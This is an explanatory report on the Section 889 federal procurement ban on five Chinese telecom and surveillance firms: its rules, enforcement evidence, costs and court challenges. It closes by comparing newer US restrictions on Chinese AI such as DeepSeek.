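# Section 889's Ban on Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua as a Model for Restricting Chinese AI

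## What does Section 889 prohibit, and how was it put into effect?

Section 889 of the fiscal year 2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly US defense policy law, bars federal agencies from buying telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It also bars agencies from contracting with firms that use such equipment themselves. Lawmakers and officials who want Chinese artificial intelligence out of government systems now cite it as a precedent because it uses the federal government's buying power against named foreign suppliers without outlawing their products for everyone else.

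An AI model reaches users differently from a router or a camera. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls, so whatever people type into the app or online interface goes to that provider. An open-weight model is a set of trained parameters that anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. If an American company runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, the developer in China receives no data by default, and the concern is instead how the model behaves, for example whether it gives slanted answers or writes insecure code. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose products several governments have restricted, offers its models both ways. Congress had network equipment and cameras in mind in 2018, rather than either kind of AI model.

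### From a committee warning to a statute

In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee published a report on its investigation into Huawei and ZTE. The committee warned that the two firms' equipment in critical infrastructure could undermine core US security interests. It recommended that government systems exclude the equipment and that contractors, especially those on sensitive programs, exclude it from their own systems. The recommendations had no legal force, but they correspond closely to the two main prohibitions Congress enacted six years later in Section 889.

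Narrower measures came in between. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–08* (2020) lists them in a notice from the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council (FAR Council), which writes the government's purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). A 2014 appropriations act required some civilian agencies to check for cyber-espionage risk before they acquired important information systems, with particular attention to companies that the Chinese state owned, directed or subsidized. The Department of Homeland Security later effectively barred civilian agencies from using software from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus maker, and Congress extended the ban to the whole government in the defense act for fiscal year 2018. The Kaspersky ban was simpler than Section 889 because it covered one company and only what agencies themselves used.

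Both chambers wanted more than that in the next year's defense bill. The House named all five Chinese companies, while the Senate named only Huawei and ZTE and tried to reinstate export-control penalties on ZTE. The negotiators who merged the two bills kept the five names and dropped the penalties, according to the conference note in Wifcon's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*, a copy of the law on a website for federal contracting specialists. Both drafts already barred contracts with companies that use the equipment, so the restriction on contractors' own use predated the negotiations. The negotiators also stressed helping rural carriers replace their equipment, a concern behind the later "rip and replace" program. President Trump signed the act, Public Law 115-232, on August 13, 2018.

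### Which equipment the law covers

All telecommunications equipment that Huawei and ZTE produce is covered equipment, whatever its purpose. Video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, which makes two-way radios, and from the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua is covered only when it is used for public safety, the security of government facilities, the physical surveillance of critical infrastructure, or "other national security purposes". The same terms apply to subsidiaries and affiliates of all five companies, and to telecommunications and surveillance services that the companies provide or that anyone else provides using their equipment.

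The list can also grow without a new law. After consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the head of the FBI, the Secretary of Defense can add telecommunications or video surveillance products from any entity that the Secretary "reasonably believes" the Chinese government owns or controls, or that is "otherwise connected to" that government. This is a low bar, and Section 889 itself gives companies no way to contest the decision. The power covers only those two kinds of product, so the Pentagon has no obvious way to use it against an AI model.

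The ban applies to equipment from a listed company only if it is a "substantial or essential component" of a system, or "critical technology" within one. Congress defined neither phrase. *The List of Forbidden Products Grows*, a law firm commentary on JD Supra, points out that the statute gives agency heads no method for deciding what is substantial or essential, and that it does not address American products containing parts from the named companies.

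The FAR Council defined some of the law's terms in a 2019 rule. A substantial or essential component is any component "necessary for the proper function or performance" of a piece of equipment, a system or a service, so even a cheap network module counts if the system cannot work properly without it. For "critical technology", the Council borrowed a definition from a 2018 law on foreign investment, which in practice refers to items on US export control lists. Akin Gump's *Agencies Release Interim Final Rule Implementing First Phase of 2019 NDAA* (2019) expresses doubt that this second definition would cover ordinary networking equipment and handsets, because export rules control much of that equipment only for anti-terrorism reasons, which the definition leaves out. It also notes that the rule did not define "necessary", "affiliate", "uses" or "system", although contractors had been asking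 about several of these terms for months.

The statute makes two exceptions. The first lets an agency buy a service that connects to someone else's facilities, "such as backhaul, roaming, or interconnection arrangements". Backhaul is the link between the edge of a network, such as a cell tower, and its core. Roaming is the use of another carrier's network when one's own is out of range, and interconnection is the handover of traffic between networks. Without this exception an agency could hardly buy phone service, since calls may pass through foreign networks that use Huawei equipment. The second exception covers telecommunications equipment that cannot route or redirect user data traffic or permit visibility into the data it handles, which shows that the drafters worried most about equipment that could read or divert communications.

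In its 2020 rule, the FAR Council read the interconnection exception as applying only to an agency's purchase of a service, not to a contractor's own use of one. A company that relies on covered equipment to obtain backhaul from its internet provider therefore cannot win a federal contract without a waiver.

### Part A, Part B and the limit on grants

Part A, Section 889(a)(1)(A), has barred agencies since August 13, 2019 from buying any equipment, system or service that uses covered equipment as a substantial or essential component or as critical technology. Part B, Section 889(a)(1)(B), has also barred them since August 13, 2020 from entering into, extending or renewing a contract with an entity that itself uses covered equipment in that way.

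Suppose a company sells office chairs to a federal agency and also owns a warehouse in another state that serves only retail customers and is guarded by Hikvision cameras. Part A does not block the chair sales, because the chairs contain no covered equipment. The company can still lose its federal business under Part B, because the 2020 rule applies that prohibition whether or not the contractor uses the equipment in federal work. If the company offered to install Hikvision cameras at a federal building, Part A would block that sale too.

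It is unclear whether the ban covers the cameras in this example. The statute covers Hikvision equipment only for the security purposes it lists, and the contractor could argue that guarding a private stock of retail goods is not one of them. The FAR rules repeat the statute's wording and do not resolve the question. A contractor that wrongly says the cameras are not covered has made a false statement to the government, so it has good reason to treat them as covered.

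The FAR Council justified this reach by arguing that covered equipment in contractors' systems could allow the theft of sensitive information, and that Chinese companies are legally required to cooperate with China's intelligence services. It added that contractors might not consider the public's security interests when they choose equipment.

In another respect, Part B is narrower than Part A. Part A's ban applies to subcontractors at every tier, since a forbidden component can enter a product anywhere in the supply chain. Part B applies only to the prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, because the Council reads that company as the only "entity" with which an agency "enters into a contract". If the warehouse owner were only a subcontractor, its cameras would not disqualify anyone. In 2020 the Council considered extending Part B to a bidder's domestic parents, subsidiaries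 and affiliates by August 2021, but it never issued the final rule, so a corporate group can still keep covered equipment in a sister company.

Since August 2020, the statute has also barred agencies from spending grant and loan money on the equipment, services or systems that Section 889 describes. This limit applies to what the money buys and has no equivalent of Part B, so the text does not disqualify a university or a rural carrier from a grant because of equipment it already owns. Agencies that run grant and loan programs must also give priority to helping affected organizations transition away from the covered equipment and services. The FAR does not cover grants, and the government issued its guidance on them separately.

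### How the rules bind contractors

Section 889's prohibitions apply directly to the heads of agencies. They apply to companies through standard text that the FAR requires in solicitations and contracts. The FAR Council wrote that text in four steps.

The Council published the Part A rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Circular 2019–05* (2019), at 84 FR 40216, on August 13, 2019, the day the prohibition took effect. This was an interim rule, which bound contractors at once and let the public comment only afterwards. The Council said Congress's one-year deadline had left no time to take comments first. A second interim rule, on December 13, 2019 (84 FR 68314), cut some of the paperwork. The Part B rule followed on July 14, 2020 (85 FR 42665), just 30 days before that prohibition began, a delay the Council attributed to the complexity of the subject and the pandemic. The last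 of the four rules appeared in the Federal Register on August 27, 2020, and took effect on October 26, according to the government's list, *Section 889 Policies*.

Together these rules created a system of self-declaration. Before a company can win a contract, it must make two formal statements, which the FAR calls representations. The first, for Part A, is whether it "will" or "will not" provide covered equipment to the government. The second, for Part B, is whether it "does" or "does not" use covered equipment, or anything that depends on it. At first a company had to make these statements with every offer. The December 2019 and August 2020 rules let it answer once a year in the System for Award Management, the database where federal vendors register, and skip the statements in each offer if the annual answer was negative.

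A company that answers "will" or "does" must disclose details such as the maker, brand, model number and intended use. The contracting officer, who signs for the agency, can then judge whether an exception applies or a waiver is worth seeking. If the company answers "will not" and "does not", the officer may rely on that unless there is a reason to question it. In November 2020, the Department of Defense announced a software tool that automates the check by looking up vendors' annual answers, in a memorandum listed on its *Cyber* page about Section 889.

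The rules apply even to commercial products, off-the-shelf goods and micro-purchases, the small buys that officials often make with a government charge card. Congress had not specified this, but the Council decided that a risky component is just as risky when the public can also buy it or when the order is small. Agencies kept some discretion, however. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, sorted its orders by risk and dropped the Part A representation for those it rated low or medium.

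#### The reasonable inquiry standard

The 2020 rule lets a company state that it "does not" use covered equipment if a "reasonable inquiry" finds none, because no company can be certain about every chip and camera in its buildings. The inquiry must be designed to uncover "any information in the entity's possession" about who produced or provided the equipment. The Council mainly had documents and other records in mind.

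The standard does not require an internal or third-party audit. Companies also do not have to open devices to see who made the parts, or seek information they do not already hold. A firm that bought a camera under an unfamiliar brand name and has no record that Dahua manufactured it can answer "does not" in good faith. Small businesses can meet this standard, but the government may not learn about banned equipment resold under another label if the contractor's records do not show who made it.

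Even a company with good records could face difficult cases. When the Council invited comments in 2020, it asked about security systems owned by a contractor's landlord and about offices in countries where covered equipment is common and alternatives may not exist, but it did not yet have answers for either case.

The clause in the 2019 rule also requires contractors to report covered equipment that they discover while performing the contract, or hear of from a subcontractor or anyone else. Within one business day, the contractor must report the supplier, brand and model number and any steps taken to limit the harm. Within ten business days, it must add further information and explain how it had tried to prevent the problem and how it will prevent another. Akin Gump's lawyers noted that the clause did not make clear whether the contractor had to report "use" by the agency, by itself or by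 a third party.

An inaccurate representation is a breach of contract and can lead to termination and financial penalties. Contractors also told the Council that they feared claims under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. They therefore have an incentive to search their records properly and keep evidence of the search, though this adds to their costs.

### Waivers

Section 889 provides two kinds of waiver. Under one, the head of an agency could grant a company a one-time waiver if the company gave a compelling reason for needing more time, an inventory of the covered equipment in its supply chain, and a plan to phase it out. The FAR set the end date for these waivers at August 13, 2021 for Part A and August 13, 2022 for Part B, so for more than four years agency heads have been unable to grant one.

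For Part B, the Council added waiver conditions that are not in the statute. An agency had to appoint a senior official for supply chain risk and share information with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, the interagency body on supply chain threats. It also had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, then give that office and the Security Council 15 days' notice before granting a waiver. Congress received the inventory and the phase-out plan within 30 days. In an emergency, the agency could skip the consultation and the advance notice. The Council expected a waiver to take at least a few weeks. It told agencies that they could reasonably give the contract to a bidder that did not need one, so few companies could count on a waiver.

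The Director of National Intelligence may separately waive the ban whenever that is in the national security interest, and the statute sets no expiry date for this power. The Defense Department, which buys from far more companies than any other agency, needed a waiver almost at once, so in August 2020 the Director gave it a temporary one from Part B, until September 30 of that year. Now that the agency waivers have lapsed, the Director's waiver is the only one left in the statute.

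### The move to FAR Part 40

The FAR text on Section 889 was originally in subpart 4.21, among miscellaneous administrative matters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole FAR, and the drafters gathered the security bans in Part 40. That part now contains Section 889, the bans on Kaspersky, TikTok and certain foreign drones, and the rule on FASCSA orders, which exclude suppliers under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

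Agencies adopted the new text before any formal rule existed, through "class deviations", which are standing permissions to depart from the published FAR. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 40* (Manning, 2026) is the deviation for the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. It moves the Section 889 prohibition to FAR 40.202(d) and replaces five provisions with one on representations, and seven clauses with one on prohibited products. The Defense Department's deviation, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (Tenaglia, 2026), places the department's additional rules on Part A in section 240.270 of its own supplement to the FAR.

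The formal proposal came in June 2026. The Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026) cites it as 91 FR 37550. The proposal absorbs the Part A and Part B rulemakings, which the law firm Wiley listed as still open in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. Contractors have therefore spent six years or more under rules that the Council never made final.

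*FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (Wiley, 2026) describes how the proposal would change the rules as well as renumber them. A company would no longer declare its compliance separately. Submitting an offer would count as representing that it complies, unless it attached a disclosure. The deadline for reporting a discovery would become 72 hours. The "reasonable inquiry" standard would apply to all the prohibitions in the merged text and would still not require an audit. The proposal would also settle some questions open since 2019. "Produced" would include equipment that a listed company designed or developed, or for which it licensed the intellectual property, so the ban would cover more equipment sold under other brands. "Critical technology" would no longer be tied to export controls and would mean technology that a system needs to function adequately. An employee's personal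 phone would not by itself count as the contractor's "use" of covered equipment, and neither would commercial sales, maintenance, testing or warranty work.

Comments on the proposal closed on July 23, 2026, and no final rule had followed by early December.

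## What did the ban achieve, and at what cost?

Section 889 can be judged by whether it removed covered equipment from federal systems, changed what contractors use, and shrank the five companies' US market. The evidence on federal systems is fairly good. No one appears to have published measurements of contractors' use before and after Part B, or of the law's own effect on the companies' US sales.

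### Federal systems

The best evidence is *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO asked six departments what covered equipment they had found since 2019, then had each of them search again between September and December 2025. Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury reported none on their IT networks. Energy found one device that may have been a false match. Defense found three and blocked them from outside access while it arranged to remove them.

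In 2019 the Defense Department had counted far more, about 1,500 covered video surveillance devices on its network, including products from subsidiaries and rebranders. More than 300 came from the five named companies, and over 40 percent of those were in secure spaces. Officials discussed what to do about them in spring 2021, could not agree, and took no further action at the time. The 2025 scan covered only the perimeter of the network, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but the drop is probably real.

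It is harder to say how much of the drop Section 889 caused. The law lets agencies keep covered equipment they already own. A Defense official told GAO that the department usually replaces cameras when their warranties expire, and that outdoor cameras last about five years. By that account, the ban worked slowly, by requiring replacements to be a different brand.

Some federal agencies still openly use equipment covered by the ban. Justice Department agents carry covered cell phones in countries where no other phones work on the local networks, under waivers from the Director of National Intelligence. Treasury still had covered analog cameras in one building in December 2025 and was buying replacements.

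GAO asked the departments to search only for the five companies' names, because there is no authoritative public list of their subsidiaries and affiliates. Network scans also miss equipment that is not connected, and they may miss classified networks. The audit is therefore good evidence that openly branded equipment is nearly gone from these departments' main networks, but it tells us much less about components and rebranded products.

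### How well self-certification worked

When the FAR Council wrote the Part B rule in 2020, it called data on covered equipment in the global supply chain "extremely limited" and asked contractors to send some. The evidence that has emerged since is about whether companies' declarations, mostly about what they sell, can be trusted.

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs an online catalog from which agencies order under its shared contracts. Between November 2018 and February 2022, it ran nine keyword searches of the catalog for banned products. The searches flagged 2,787 items, of which staff confirmed 32 as prohibited, on 23 contracts. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items* (2023), all 23 contractors had declared that they did not provide or use such items. The auditors checked the declarations only of companies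 already found offering banned items, so the result can't be used as an error rate for contractors in general. The audit also covered the separate Kaspersky ban, and some of the items were antivirus software.

The auditors then read the price lists of 34 contracts, including those 23, and found that four still offered prohibited items. One contractor kept an item on its list for months after GSA twice modified the contract to remove it. Ten of the 32 items had reappeared in the catalog under slightly different part numbers, although GSA later said only two of them still contained prohibited software. GSA knew of more than 400 subsidiaries and affiliates of the companies but did not begin looking for their products until February 2022. It also had no process for telling agencies that they had bought something banned. GSA agreed with the auditors' recommendations, which included tougher consequences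 for repeat offenders.

Prosecutors have brought cases against sellers who hid who made the equipment. The IRS's *Aventura Technologies, Inc. pleads guilty to wire fraud and illegal importation* (2024) describes a long-running scheme in which Aventura, a New York company, bought Chinese-made security equipment and resold it as American, including to federal agencies and the military. The company pleaded guilty in March 2024. Much of the scheme took place before the ban took effect. Treasury learned from the investigation that it had cameras covered by the ban in its own buildings.

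In January 2024 federal prosecutors charged the chief executive of a New Jersey camera seller with wire fraud and making false statements. According to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm blog, he allegedly told police departments and prosecutors' offices that his cameras complied with Section 889, while asking the Chinese supplier to leave its branding off. The customers bought about $35 million of equipment, roughly $15 million of it with federal money. 404 Media's *New Jersey Used COVID Relief Funds to Buy Banned Chinese Surveillance Cameras* identifies the federal money as pandemic relief funds. If the charges are accurate, the limit on grant spending failed because the buyers relied on the seller's word. Neither case tested a contractor's statement about its own use of equipment, so there is still little evidence of how accurate Part B declarations are.

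### The government's estimate of compliance costs

In the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), the FAR Council estimated that Part B would cost the public at least $12 billion in its first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. Each line of the estimate multiplies assumed hours of work by $94.76, an hourly rate based on a mid-level federal salary doubled to cover overheads.

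| Task | Calculation | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the new solicitation text | 20 hours × $94.76 × 387,967 registered vendors | $735 million |
| Reading the new contract clause | 8 hours × $94.76 × 102,792 contract winners | $78 million |
| Training staff | 4 hours × $94.76 × 387,967 registered vendors | $147 million |
| Making a statement with each offer | 3 hours × $94.76 × 102,792 contract winners × 378 statements | $11 billion |
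| Reporting equipment found later | 3 hours × $94.76 × 5,140 contractors × 5 reports | $7.3 million |

The Council assumed that government staff would spend as long reviewing each statement as the company spent writing it, which added $11 billion in government costs. The figures for later years are lower mainly because they cover only companies new to federal contracting.

More than nine tenths of the $12 billion comes from the assumption that every contractor would spend three hours on a new statement 378 times a year. The August 2020 switch to annual statements removed most of that work. At the same hourly rate, a three-hour annual statement from every registered vendor would cost about $110 million.

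The $12 billion estimate is too high for the paperwork and omits what may be the largest real costs. The Council had no reliable data on what it would cost companies to search their records or replace equipment, so it put no figure on either. It expected contractors to pass on some of their costs in higher prices and some firms to leave the federal market, especially in commercial and fast-moving technology, where the government is often a minor customer. The Council acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" in its estimate.

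### State and local buyers

Section 889 limited federal purchases and grants, so a school district could still spend local taxes on Hikvision cameras. *Banned in D.C.* (Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios, 2022), written with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined how often that happened. It used public procurement records collected by the data company GovSpend.

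Corrigan and colleagues found at least 1,681 state and local bodies that bought equipment or services from the five companies between 2015 and 2021. According to StateScoop, they included 938 public schools, 482 local agencies, 161 public universities and 49 state governments. The purchases came to about $45 million, according to Axios' *Governments bought Chinese telecom gear despite warnings* (2022). One Michigan university accounted for $15.1 million, while nearly 1,500 buyers made fewer than five purchases each. Corrigan and colleagues gave the dollar total little weight because, they argued, a cheap device can let an intruder into a network as easily as an expensive one.

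Corrigan called the count "a lowball estimate" in Route Fifty's *Public Entities in Nearly Every State Use Federally-Banned Foreign Tech, Report Says* (2022), because the records do not describe products in a standard way. But the count also includes many purchases made before Section 889 became law, since the period begins more than three years earlier. The figures for 2021 are more informative because both Part A and the limit on grants were in force by then. State and local bodies still made more than 600 purchases that year, though transactions had fallen since 2018.

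The fall suggests that the federal ban, or the warnings around it, influenced some buyers the ban did not cover. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the ban from that of the warnings. Only five states (Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, Texas and Vermont) had passed procurement limits of their own, and CSET found loopholes in some of them. The federal ban applied only to federal money, so most other public buyers could still choose for themselves, and many chose the cheaper or more familiar product.

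### From a purchasing rule to a market ban

Congress closed much of this gap through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment for the whole country. As Judge Pan (2024) explains in *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of March 2020 ordered the FCC to publish a list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, now called the Covered List. The FCC must add whatever certain other authorities have identified as a risk, and does not make that judgment itself. One ground for listing under the act is that the equipment meets Section 889's definition of covered equipment.

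All five companies were on the list when the FCC published it in March 2021. At first, this meant only that carriers could not spend FCC subsidies on the listed equipment. Then the Secure Equipment Act of November 2021 required the FCC to stop approving such equipment. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, so refusing it keeps new models from every buyer, public or private. The FCC's ban took effect in November 2022. Until then, Corrigan told a trade publication quoted by CSET, the equipment had "still been widely available" to states, companies and individuals.

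The ban had a large gap, because devices that the FCC had already authorized could stay on sale. In June 2026 the agency blocked imports of these older products from Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision (Mullick 2026, *US expands ban on Chinese telecom equipment imports*). Since October 13, 2026, the FCC has also refused devices from other manufacturers that contain certain components from listed companies. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley 2026) describes the first two cases, a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon.

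The list originally named suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that the FCC now also adds whole categories of foreign-made products, as it did with drones in December 2025. On paper, these rules apply to any foreign country, but most observers think they target China.

### Rip and replace

Neither Section 889 nor the import rules paid for removing equipment already in American phone networks. Small rural carriers had bought Huawei and ZTE equipment because it was cheap, and many could not afford to replace it. The 2020 Secure Networks Act therefore created the reimbursement program known as "rip and replace", and Congress gave it $1.9 billion that December.

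This fell far short of the roughly $4.98 billion in costs that the FCC approved in 2022, so the agency could promise carriers only around 40 cents on the dollar. Some carriers delayed the work or warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. In December 2024, more than six years after Congress first raised the carriers' problem in Section 889, it let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury and repay it from an auction of radio spectrum.

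The program provides one of the few firm figures for removal costs, but it covers only smaller carriers' equipment from two of the five companies. The FAR Council's estimate for Part B includes no comparable removal cost.

### The court challenges

Huawei sued in March 2019 in the Eastern District of Texas, where it had its US headquarters. It mainly argued that Section 889 is a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. It also argued that Congress had denied it due process and taken over the work of the courts and the executive.

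Judge Amos Mazzant ruled for the government in February 2020. A law that names someone is an attainder only if it also punishes them. Courts decide whether it does by comparing the law with historical punishments, asking whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and looking for an intent to punish in the legislative record. Mazzant found no punishment under any of these tests. Huawei could still sell to everyone except the federal government, and its customers could choose between its equipment and federal contracts. Congress had a plausible protective purpose in keeping the equipment away from government networks and money. Critical remarks by individual legislators did not prove that Congress as a whole meant to punish. He relied heavily on a 2018 appeals court decision that upheld the Kaspersky ban on similar grounds.

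This reasoning depends partly on how limited the ban was, because losing one customer, even a very large one, is different from being unable to sell any new products in the country. Hikvision and Dahua faced the latter under the FCC's 2022 order, but they challenged it on narrower grounds, arguing that their cameras did not belong on the Covered List and that the FCC had defined "critical infrastructure" too broadly. The definition mattered because the FCC's ban, like Section 889, covers their cameras only for certain uses.

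In April 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected the argument about the list. When Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act, it knew that the list included the two companies' products and that the FCC's proposal discussed them by name. By ordering the FCC to go ahead, Congress had ratified the list as it stood, so the companies could no longer dispute their place on it.

The companies won their challenge to the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure, which had included anything "connected to" 16 broad sectors of the economy or 55 critical functions, such as supplying water or conducting elections. The court objected that such a test could count coffee shops, used car lots and dry cleaners as critical infrastructure, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The court struck down that part of the order and told the FCC to write a definition that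 fits the statute.

The victory did not get new cameras onto the market. Cooley's *Court Instructs FCC to Amend Definition of ‘Critical Infrastructure’* (2024) notes that both companies stayed on the list and still needed the FCC's approval. In February 2025 Hikvision went back to court to seek an order making the FCC act on its applications. Hikvision said the agency had finally conceded there was a "freeze" on them, according to Communications Daily's *Hikvision Asks DC Circuit to Order FCC Action on Device Certification Requests* (2025).

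### Where the companies stand now

The companies reject the accusations behind these measures. Huawei denies that it spies for the Chinese government, and when it sued in 2019 it said Congress had never produced evidence to support the restrictions. Hikvision says its products do not threaten US security. Dahua's executives have denied wrongdoing, though Biometric Update's *Tiny US surveillance firm accused of rebranding Dahua for local sales* reports that they admitted marketing software meant to recognize ethnicity from faces.

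The companies' legal position in the United States has kept getting worse. Huawei and ZTE cannot get new telecommunications equipment authorized, and the FCC has moved to stop imports of older models from both companies and from Hikvision. Hikvision has opened another case over the FCC's decision to list modular transmitters, the ready-made radio parts that manufacturers build into devices. In April 2026 the agency was arguing that Hikvision had no standing to bring the case, according to *Hikvision Lacks Standing In FCC Fight, DC Circ. Told* (Dreid, 2026). An import ban does not remove cameras already installed in American shops, schools and offices, and there is no public count of how many are still running.

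## Which measures apply the same method to Chinese AI models, chips and devices?

By early December 2026, the US government had barred DeepSeek from defense, intelligence and civilian agency systems. It had also restricted Chinese drones and scheduled a ban on chips from three Chinese manufacturers. These measures resemble Part A of Section 889 more than Part B. None of the AI model restrictions now in force bars a company from government work for using Chinese AI elsewhere in its business.

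| Measure | Status | Who must comply | What it restricts | Which suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Law, in force | Agencies; contractors, even outside federal work | Telecom and surveillance equipment | Five named companies; the Pentagon can add others |
| Section 1532 | Law, in force | Defense Department; its contractors, on its contracts | AI models and applications | DeepSeek and High Flyer; others if the Pentagon issues guidance |
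| Section 6604 | Law, in force | Intelligence agencies | DeepSeek and its successors | DeepSeek |
| Order 2026-01 | FASCSA order, in force | Civilian agencies; contractors, on contract work | DeepSeek products and some third-party products | DeepSeek and affiliates |
| GSA's AI clause | In use; formal rule to follow | Companies selling AI under contracts with the clause | Language models that handle government data | None named |
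| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Agencies | AI from foreign adversaries | A list kept by the Federal Acquisition Security Council |
| Cassidy–Rosen bill | Bill | Contractors, on contract work | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Section 5949 | Law; ban starts December 2027 | Agencies and their suppliers | Products and services containing certain chips | Three named chipmakers; officials can add others |
| American Security Drone Act | Law, in force | Agencies and users of federal money | Drones | Defined by ties to China and by existing lists |
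| FCC drone listing | In force | Anyone bringing a new model to market | Drones and key components | All foreign producers |
| American Security Robotics Act | Bill | Agencies | Ground robots | Defined by ties to foreign adversaries |

### The Pentagon's ban

Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order DeepSeek's AI off the department's systems and devices. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* shows that it extends to "successor" AI and to any developer that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. The ban covers both hosted and open-weight models, so a defense office cannot avoid it by running DeepSeek's model on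 its own servers.

The rule for contractors is much narrower than Part B. It bars them from using the banned AI only "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. If the office chair company described earlier used DeepSeek to write advertisements for its retail customers, it could still sell chairs to the Pentagon, but a rule copied from Part B would disqualify it.

Section 889 bars agencies from signing certain contracts, while Section 1532 bars the contractor from using the AI. Section 1532 does not mention subcontractors or grants, and it does not require companies to certify anything. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm commentary that traces Section 1532 to Section 889, predicts that companies will have to certify compliance anyway, with False Claims Act liability if their certifications are wrong.

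For AI from other Chinese developers, Section 1532 requires the Secretary only to "consider" guidance excluding it where the Secretary finds a national security risk. Contractors would have to stop using that AI in defense work only if the Secretary issued the guidance. Some accounts make the section sound stronger. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it as a ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Freshfields reads it in much the same way.

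The guidance could cover any AI developer based in one of the four countries or under their unmitigated ownership, control or influence. It could also cover developers on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US trade blacklists, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Until the guidance is issued, the law does not restrict models from Alibaba, whose Qwen family is among the most widely used open-weight models in the world.

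The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, national security testing, counterterrorism and other military operations, or "mission critical functions". Unlike the agency waivers under Section 889, these waivers have no end date and do not require the contractor to submit a phase-out plan. The Secretary must take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk.

Under Section 6604 of the same act, the Director of National Intelligence must write guidelines requiring the removal of DeepSeek and its successors from intelligence agencies' systems, according to the Congressional Research Service.

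### The order for civilian agencies

Restrictions for civilian agencies came next and did not require new legislation. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the Federal Acquisition Security Council can recommend that the government exclude a supplier or remove its products. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The first public order, in September 2025, excluded the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis from intelligence agencies' purchasing.

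FASCSA orders can cover software and cloud services, which the Pentagon's power to add companies to Section 889 cannot. FASCSA also gives suppliers more protection. The Council must normally notify a supplier and let it respond, and the supplier can challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 against DeepSeek. The order is dated July 24, 2026, but the department did not disclose it until October, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026). The Federal Register published it on October 20.

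The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately and to take their products off approved product lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove those products from their systems or seek an exception. This goes further than Section 889, which lets agencies keep covered equipment they already own. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the notice at length, reports that national security systems and systems for compartmented intelligence are exempt. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek.

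Most of the risks in the order concern DeepSeek's hosted service:

- The company's servers are in China, where the government has broad authority to access private companies' infrastructure.
- Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it track users.
- Prompts typed by federal employees or vendors could give China useful intelligence.
- Security researchers found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

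The stated risk that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" is the only one that clearly applies to a model that an agency downloads and runs itself. But the order bans DeepSeek's products however an agency runs them.

It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase it does not define. A customer service tool that sends questions to DeepSeek's servers would surely count, and a product that contains a downloaded DeepSeek model probably would too. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a derivative model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, or ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. On the broadest reading, an agency would have to find out how its suppliers made their software as well as what the software contains. According to Bot Mutiny, only the removal instruction mentions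 these products, but an agency would gain little by buying something it then had to remove.

Agencies had 60 days from "issuance" to request an exception. If that period began on July 24, it ended on September 22, four weeks before the public could read the order. If it began on publication, it ends on December 19. The notice does not specify which start date applies, though the order's own date favors the earlier deadline. A request must give a compelling justification, such as harm to a mission-critical function, and describe any measures that would reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, approves or rejects requests in writing. The order encourages, but does not require, agencies to monitor network traffic and log unusual activity until removal is complete.

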